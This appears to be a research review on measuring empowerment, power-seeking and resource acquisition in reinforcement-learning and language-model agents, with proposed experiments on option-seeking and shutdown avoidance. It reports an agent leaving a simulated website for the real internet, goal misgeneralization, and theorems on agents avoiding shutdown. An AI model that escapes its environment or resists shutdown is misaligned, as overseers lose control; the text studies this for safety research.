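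In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate effective empowerment for agents that observe and act through text. They train one network to score how well a later observation fits the current one, and another that also takes the agent's action as input. Their estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, its rank correlation with values obtained by counting was 0.80 to 0.94. When they varied the wording used to describe the same gridworld states, the typical error was about 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 for the learned estimate.

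Effective empowerment depends heavily on the agent's skill. In one gridworld, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 when Song and colleagues stopped instructing the agent to reason before acting, although the grid was the same. It also tracked task performance better than visitation entropy, which measures the variety of states visited. In a customer-service benchmark, effective empowerment's rank correlation with reward was 0.71, while visitation entropy's was −0.71 because weaker models made more varied tool calls.

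But some high scores were unrelated to completing the task. In the retail part of that benchmark, where all the models did badly, small models made up many invalid tool calls, and the varied error messages raised their estimates. In a web-browsing test, one model left the simulated site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks. The estimate did reflect one clear gain in access, as typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. The negative value is an artefact of the approximation.

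### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues used empowerment to compare people and agents in the same game. They recruited 24 adults and 51 children, and analysed the play of all the adults and 26 children aged eight or over. Each person watched a short video about the controls and then played Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no score on the screen and no stated aim. About half of the adults and three quarters of the children had played Minecraft.

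Lidayan and colleagues compared these players with their NovelD, APT and reward-trained agents, and with a random agent. Because the players had each completed between 5 and 28 episodes, the researchers analyzed 25 episodes from each agent, spread evenly over its training.

They measured empowerment over the same simplified situations as their measure of variety (the cell the player faces, the inventory and recent gains). For each situation, they counted what each action led to one step later, ignoring movement, then computed empowerment from these counts and summed it over all situations.

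Adults had higher state entropy (variety) and empowerment (control) than children and all the agents. NovelD matched the rewarded agent on empowerment, although it achieved less, and both had higher empowerment than the children. In every group, entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the better signal early in exploration and empowerment later. Among the people, entropy and empowerment both correlated with achievements, but information gain did not. The researchers suspect this is because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

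#### What experienced empowerment measures

The steady rise in empowerment may not mean that players were getting into stronger positions. Two players standing beside a table with the same amount of wood have the same real options, but their scores can differ if only one has ever pressed the button for making a pickaxe. Lidayan and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a player's experienced empowerment.

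Several features of the calculation tie it to experience:

- A situation that the player has never been in adds nothing, and the total can grow each time the player acts in a new one.
- The calculation treats an untried action as equally likely to lead to any situation. Lidayan and colleagues say that this corresponds to low empowerment, which is true where the player has tried nothing. But after a single try, the formula as they state it gives almost 1 bit, because one known result is easy to tell apart from a result spread over many situations. This holds even if the action did nothing.
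- A few tries can make chance look like control. Suppose a player has two actions, and each leads to one of the same two results at random. Real empowerment is 0, but after one try of each action, the counts show different results half of the time and then give 1 bit.
- The inventory is part of the situation. Facing a tree with no logs, one log or two logs makes three situations, each with its own contribution from the choice between chopping and waiting. Collecting logs can therefore raise the total even if the player never uses them.

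NovelD tied with the rewarded agent, which shows that the two had experienced about the same number of distinguishable effects of their actions. One could compare the players' positions by averaging empowerment over the states each player occupied, using the same transition probabilities for everyone, preferably the game's own. The result would still depend on how one describes a state, a limitation Lidayan and colleagues point out.

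### Agents that seek empowerment

Estimating empowerment from experience also affects what an agent does when empowerment is its reward. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) built a gridworld with deadly lava and slippery ice, where the agent starts in a corner and has to pass between walls and lava to reach the rest of the world. They compared bonuses for novelty, information gain and one-step empowerment in agents that kept tables of their experience, running each bonus five times for 10,000 steps.

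The agents that sought information gain discovered the most states but often died. They kept returning to the ice to learn its unpredictable behaviour and slid into the lava. The agents that sought empowerment never died, but they stayed in their starting state. Agents given the sum of the two bonuses explored broadly and died less often.

The way the agents estimate transitions helps explain why empowerment kept them at the start. On ordinary floor, moving forward, turning left and turning right have three different results, even in front of a wall, where moving forward changes nothing. Every familiar floor state therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In an unfamiliar state, the agent initially assumes that every action could lead anywhere, which gives 0 bits. The agent therefore gains nothing by moving until it has learned what its actions do elsewhere, which it can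 only learn by moving.

An agent that stays inside survives without acquiring anything. Under the original definition of POWER, it loses little by staying if it is far-sighted and could leave and return safely. Under the version that counts only policies the agent knows, it gives up the power it would gain by learning what lies beyond the exit.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tested Dreamer agents, which learn a world model from images. They measured these agents' empowerment under random actions, because finding the best mix of actions took too much computation. The agents explored the whole starting room but still didn't get past the lava. In other worlds without randomness, they settled into what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", often far from walls and lava. Where obstacles moved at random, the same empowerment bonus made them roam continuously to keep their influence over what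 happened next, while agents that sought information gain stayed near the start and watched the obstacles.

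## Telling resource acquisition apart from task competence

Empowerment and POWER measure what an agent could do, not what it has collected. Studies of Crafter usually measure collecting through achievements, which also measure how well the agent plays. Of the 22 achievements, 13 are for obtaining a material, a tool or a drink, two are for eating, and four are for placing something the player had to collect first. Only defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton and waking up require no resources. A skilled agent will therefore collect a lot whatever its reasons, and an agent that collects many different things will get a good score.

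### Where drinking and the score part

Hafner also trained three agents on Crafter's reward for one million steps, as long as the exploring agents. PPO learns a policy directly from the images, Rainbow estimates the value of each action, and DreamerV2 trains its policy inside a learned world model. The table compares their success rates with those of RND, which received no reward.

| | RND | PPO | Rainbow | DreamerV2 |
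|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 52.1% | 30.3% | 24.0% | 80.0% |
| Collecting wood | 49.6% | 83.0% | 74.9% | 92.7% |
| Making a wood pickaxe | 2.5% | 21.1% | 4.8% | 59.6% |
| Eating a cow | 0.9% | 12.0% | 26.1% | 17.1% |
| Waking up after sleep | 7.8% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| Crafter score | 2.0% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 10.0% |

RND drank in more episodes than PPO and Rainbow, yet its score was less than half of theirs. Because the score averages all 22 success rates on a logarithmic scale, the difference in drinking hardly affects it. If RND had drunk as rarely as PPO, its score would have fallen only from about 2.02% to 1.95%. Waking up after sleep accounts for the largest single part of PPO's lead, about 17% on the logarithmic scale.

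RND collected less wood and made fewer tools than PPO, so this comparison does not show that it was more inclined to acquire resources. DreamerV2 drank in 80% of its episodes, which is evidence against concluding that a task reward discourages drinking. PPO's low figures also depend partly on its settings. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) raised PPO's score from 4.6% to 10.3% by tuning a few settings.

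Training length also matters. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* follows a PPO agent that received a symbolic description of the game instead of images. It drank in 25% of episodes after about a million steps, 61% after ten million, and 100% after ten billion.

### Five measures of acquisition

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes how the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a collection of text-based games, records power separately from success at a game. Besides game points, the benchmark's annotations track four sources of power: physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power score is the sum of these four, so it depends on what the annotators chose to count.

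In Crafter, researchers can read the exact inventory counts, so they would not need annotators. They could use these counts and a record of the agent's path to calculate the following measures.

#### Pickups per opportunity

Dividing the logs an agent collects by the number of steps on which it faces a tree measures its tendency to take wood. An agent that chooses among Crafter's 17 actions at random will chop on about one such step in 17, or 5.9%. If a wandering agent collects 59 logs in 1,000 such steps and a random agent collects 6 in 100, the wanderer has about ten times as much wood but is no more likely to take it when it faces a tree.

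This rate can mislead because agents create their own opportunities. An agent that crosses the map to reach a tree and then hesitates in front of it will have a low rate, even though it went out of its way for wood.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a baseline that avoids this problem. Their agents learned to run to the end of a level in the game CoinRun instead of to the coin. They calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level hit a moved coin more often than this baseline, so they weren't ignoring it completely. In a survival game, one could scatter items that the agent picks up by walking over them, make half of them invisible, and compare how many visible and invisible items it collects.

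#### Stock beyond any use

An agent's surplus is the number of items it holds minus the number it could still use. In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, each chest takes one key to open, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. An agent that holds five keys when two chests remain has a surplus of three.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization: an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

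In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, then tested them on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, where seven keys had no use. With ordinary training, goal misgeneralization persisted until about 10% of the training mazes had plenty of keys.

If an agent collects more keys than it can use, that is evidence against the keys having only instrumental value to it. An agent that wants keys only to open three chests should stop at three, while one that has come to treat keys as a goal will keep collecting them. But identifying a surplus requires knowing how many keys the agent could use. An agent that can't see how many chests remain may sensibly keep a reserve, and for an agent with a novelty bonus, an eighth key may be useful simply because it changes what the agent observes.

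#### What the agent gives up

Suppose an exploring agent usually visits 50 new cells in 100 steps, but only 44 when it makes a detour to fetch an item. It has given up six new cells for the item. An experimenter can move the item further away to find the most new cells the agent will give up for it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar trade-off in a gridworld where agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. In 200-step episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step episodes.

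An agent may also collect fewer apples because it lacks skill. To distinguish poor skill from pursuit of another goal, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely the agent's path would be under a policy that pursues some goal and under one that has no goal. In a small gridworld, they assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-directedness when a policy walked reliably to the wrong square, but only 0.07 when it got stuck. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. An item may also later make up for the detour taken to collect it, so one has to compare whole episodes and not just the detour.

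#### Acquisition at equal skill

Another approach is to compare agents at points in training when they have the same score. If two agents both score 2.0% but one ends its episodes with 12 logs and the other with 8, the score can't explain the difference.

Crafter's score already rewards collecting wood, so matching agents on it removes part of the difference one wants to measure. Using only the three achievements that need no resources doesn't work well either. Applying the score's formula to Hafner's success rates for these three gives 1.5% for RND, 3.7% for the random agent, 6.0% for PPO and 17.7% for Rainbow, a ranking that mostly reflects which agents slept and which killed zombies.

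Map coverage, which Lidayan and colleagues measured separately from achievements, is a better measure for matching exploring agents. If two agents have covered equally large parts of the map, covering more ground can't explain why one collected more wood. But agents that match on one measure of skill can still differ on others. In their study, the reward-trained agent did about as well as adults on achievements per episode, while the adults did better on state entropy and empowerment. Researchers would therefore need to choose the measure before seeing the results.

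#### Time alive per danger met

How long an agent lives depends partly on how much danger it meets, so one could divide its lifetime by the number of monsters it encounters. An agent that lives 600 steps and meets 12 zombies scores 50 steps per encounter. An agent that hides in a corner, meets one zombie and dies after 300 steps scores 300, although it lived half as long. The ratio should therefore be reported alongside the share of encounters each agent survives.

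A short lifetime doesn't necessarily mean that an agent lacks skill, so an experimenter who measures only lifetimes might misjudge its competence. The PPO agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* learned to unlock almost every achievement, but it ended 69% of its 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava. In 99.2% of these cases its food, water or energy had fallen to two or below, and in 71.8% it predicted negative future reward. Starving would have reduced its reward, whereas lava ended the episode without a penalty. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not walk into lava in this way. The first agent's behaviour fits Martin, Everitt and Hutter's result that an agent prefers death when all its future rewards would be negative.

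### Changing the items

The measures show how much an agent collects, but not why. Controlled changes to the game can help separate three explanations: the agent seeks new images, it comes across more items because it walks further, or it collects items for what they make possible later.

| Change to the game | New images | Walking further | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a log with its own inventory icon that no recipe accepts | Takes it as readily as a real log until the icon is familiar | Takes it as often per encounter as a real log | Stops taking it after learning that it is useless |
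| Remove the icon of a useful item | Takes the item less often | No change | Keeps taking it, if the agent can remember that it has it |
| Quadruple the number of trees | Stops once wood has become familiar | Collects up to four times as much | Collects about as much as it can use, but sooner |

For the first change, the useless log should be as striking as the real one. One could colour one kind red and the other blue, then swap the colours for half the agents, so that a preference for red isn't mistaken for a preference for useful things.

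Stanić and colleagues have already built versions of the other two. They removed the whole panel that shows the inventory and the player's condition. The tuned PPO agent's score fell from 10.3% to 6.9%, and a similar agent with a memory fell from 10.4% to 7.7%. The game still rewarded both agents for collecting items, so the lower scores reflect a harder game. If an exploring agent collects less without the panel, its drop is evidence for the first explanation only to the extent that it exceeds the drop in a comparable reward-trained agent. Hiding only the items would also be better, because an agent that can't see its water level doesn't know when to drink.

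To vary the abundance of resources, Stanić and colleagues created worlds with 764 or 52 trees instead of the usual 189. The rich world also has 3 zombies instead of the usual 15, and the poor one has 60, so agents may collect more in the rich world just because they live longer. A clean test would change only the number of trees. It would also train a separate agent in each world, because skills transfer badly between them. A PPO agent trained in the rich world scored 14.6% there and 3.0% in the poor one.

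A fourth control does the opposite of the useless log: it changes how useful objects look. Stanić and colleagues made four colour variants of trees, cows and several other objects. If an exploring agent that knows only one colour of tree makes detours to reach the others, it is probably seeking new images. If it ignores them, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not recognise them as trees. PPO's score fell from 10.5% to 7.3% when it trained with one variant and was tested only on the other three. All these agents trained on the game's reward, so their scores don't test the predictions in the table.

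### What an agent's value function can show

Many agents contain a value function, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. Researchers can add an item to the state, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the prediction rises. But a higher prediction doesn't by itself show that the agent values the item as a means.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains the difficulty with a three-state example. A common state gives a reward of 0, an instrumental goal gives −1, and a terminal goal gives a large reward M. The agent can reach the terminal goal only through the instrumental goal, and then returns to the common state, usually for a long time. With M = 20 and γ = 0.9, the instrumental goal has a value of at least −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, despite its negative reward. An agent that treats the instrumental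 goal as a means moves on at once. If the agent instead received a reward of M/20 for being there, and its stays in the common state were long enough, its best policy would be to remain at the instrumental goal forever.

Testing whether an agent values an item as a means requires varying whether the item is useful. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* does this with diamonds, which the player can mine only with an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond of the episode, and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of cases, the value function was higher for the original state, with both present, than for any of the three alternatives. An arbitrary ranking would put the original state first 25% of the time.

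This is good evidence, but an agent that valued both objects separately would pass the same test. Suppose it added 1 for any diamond and 0.5 for any pickaxe. The combination would still come first, at 1.5. A stricter test asks whether the pickaxe is worth more when there is a diamond to mine:

[V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(diamond, no pickaxe)] − [V(no diamond, pickaxe) − V(no diamond, no pickaxe)]

This difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for an agent that values the pickaxe and the diamond separately, and positive for one that values the pickaxe only because of the diamond. Another result from the same study makes it unlikely that the agent values them separately. When the researchers swapped inventories between early and late moments of an episode, the late inventory lowered the predicted value at both moments in 89.1% of episodes. Crafter rewards each achievement only once, so a full inventory means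 that little reward is left. Since items usually lower the prediction, a pickaxe that raises it next to a diamond probably does so because the agent can use it to mine the diamond.

The results for water and food are closer to the stricter test, because they compare differences in value. In 82% of the states tested, the presence of water raised the value function's estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health, and the figure for cows was 83%. But the method can also fail to detect that an item is useful as a means. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, yet the value function typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone alone. The researchers think the general effect of a fuller inventory hides the pickaxe's usefulness when stone is so common.

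Their agent trained on Crafter's reward, and the same probe would be harder to interpret in an exploring agent. There, picking up an item is worth

immediate bonus + γ · [V(with the item) − V(without it)]

If a new pickaxe icon brings an immediate bonus of 0.3 and raises the predicted later bonus by 0.5, most of the pickaxe's value to the agent comes from the later bonus. But that bonus may come either from stone the agent can now mine or from familiar landscapes that look new with a pickaxe in the corner of the screen. Telling the two apart would require repeating the probe with an agent trained without item icons.

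An agent's value function may also not match its behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value function was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. Probing can therefore support an explanation of behaviour, but it can't replace the behavioural controls.

### Proposed experiment: options against novelty

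The experiment proposed below would test whether exploring agents choose to have more options when those options bring nothing new. Adults seem to like having options. Lidayan and colleagues cite a study in which adults playing an alchemy game tended to create elements that allowed more reactions later. But new elements in such a game also bring novelty, so an experiment has to vary options and novelty independently.

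An agent stands in front of two doors, each leading to four rooms from which it can't return. Behind a free door, the agent picks a room and stays there. Behind a forced door, the game puts it in one at random. Familiar doors lead to rooms the agent has seen thousands of times, and novel doors lead to rooms with new wall patterns on every visit. The colour of a door shows which kind it is.

Every door has four possible rooms behind it, so counting reachable states can't distinguish a free door, where the agent chooses the room, from a forced door, where it doesn't. With independent uniform rewards, though, the agent's POWER is 4/5 behind a free door and 1/2 behind a forced one. Its empowerment is 2 bits behind a free door and 0 bits behind a forced one. The four rooms behind a door are equally familiar or equally new, so choosing among them brings no extra novelty.

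| Choice | An agent that seeks options | An agent that seeks novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Free and familiar, or forced and familiar | Free | No preference |
| Forced and familiar, or forced and novel | No preference | Novel |
| Free and familiar, or forced and novel | Free and familiar | Forced and novel |

The idea for the forced doors comes from research with people. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, showed 80 children and 120 adults three machines. One always made stars of the same size, one made stars that matched the size of the slot the player used, and one made stars of random sizes. Asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 75% of the adults and 49% of the children chose the second, which offered both variety and control. When the question was about play, 59% of the adults still chose it, but the children's choices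 were spread almost evenly. Variety without control is therefore different from having options, and the preference for control may depend on having a task.

The agents also need to know what is behind the doors before the test. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* describes experiments in which participants learned the rewards before their preference for choice was tested. They preferred to choose freely even when both options had the same expected reward. For artificial agents, a coin toss could decide the door on half of the training trials, so that each of the two doors gets at least about a quarter of the visits. The experimenter would then switch off learning, so that the bonus no longer shrinks, and record the agents' choices.

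Each independently trained agent counts as one observation. If agents have no real preference, the chance that 15 or more out of 20 favour the free door is about 2%. Agents rewarded for empowerment should choose the free doors, so including a group of them would show whether the set-up can detect option-seeking.

Suppose agents trained with a novelty bonus had to choose between visiting new rooms and being able to choose among several familiar ones. If they gave up the new rooms, the bonus could not easily explain it. If they chose the new rooms, their survival in Atari games would be weaker evidence of a general preference for keeping options open.

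### Proposed experiment: many rearranged rewards

A second proposal tests the claim about most reward functions directly. It uses a fully observable environment with seven states that meets the theorems' conditions. From the start, one action leads to a shutdown state and the other to a junction with four rooms. The agent can't stay at the start or the junction, and once it enters the shutdown state or a room, it stays there forever. Each state gets a different whole-number reward from 0 to 6, which gives 5,040 possible reward functions.

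At γ = 0.99, the agent's best policy depends only on which of the five lasting states has the highest reward. Shutdown is best in 1,008 arrangements and the junction in the other 4,032, or 80%. An experimenter could draw 200 arrangements at random and train a new agent on each. Each agent would train over many runs of 1,000 steps, and the algorithm would not carry reward over from one run to the next. The shutdown state would keep giving its own reward, as in the theorems, until the run ended.

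About 160 of the 200 agents should avoid shutdown if they learn the best policies, and about 100 if their choice has nothing to do with the rewards. But most agents would also survive if they avoided shutdown whatever the rewards were, so the total alone can't show that the rewards drive the choice. The experimenter should also check whether the roughly 40 agents for which shutdown is best choose it. One could then swap the shutdown reward with that of the best room and train each agent again. If training is retargetable in the way Turner and Tadepalli require, the choices should reverse.

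Varying the number of rooms provides a further check, because the share of arrangements that favour the junction rises from half with one room to 90% with nine. The most informative version would apply Thorstad's Dreamland objection by replacing the shutdown state with 16 game-over screens, among which the agent can choose. Counting reward functions then implies that 80% of agents will choose game over, whereas a general tendency to survive implies that they will still avoid it.

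The same method could test the idea that agents accumulate resources, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture. Suppose an agent can take a key, which it can't put down again, before it enters one of four rooms. Each room counts as a different state with and without the key. If the key opens nothing, four of the eight lasting states require it, so half of the arrangements favour taking it. If it opens four more rooms, eight of the twelve lasting states require it, and about 67% of arrangements favour taking it when γ is close to 1. Whether a trained agent tends to take a key should therefore depend on what the key opens.

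Exploring agents would form a comparison group in the same environments, with the rewards hidden. Twenty agents with the same novelty bonus would represent only one objective, so their results should not be pooled with those of the 200 reward-trained agents. If nearly all the exploring agents avoided shutdown even where most of the reward-trained agents chose it, their survival would be poor evidence of how agents with other goals would behave.

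It would make sense to start with agents that keep a table of values, because they should find the best policies, and then train neural networks on images of the same environments. If the table-based agents produced the predicted 80% and the networks did not, that would suggest the difference comes from how networks learn. Even a clear success would not show which goals agents acquire outside such experiments, because, as Krakovna and Kramar point out, those goals are not a random draw from all possible rewards.
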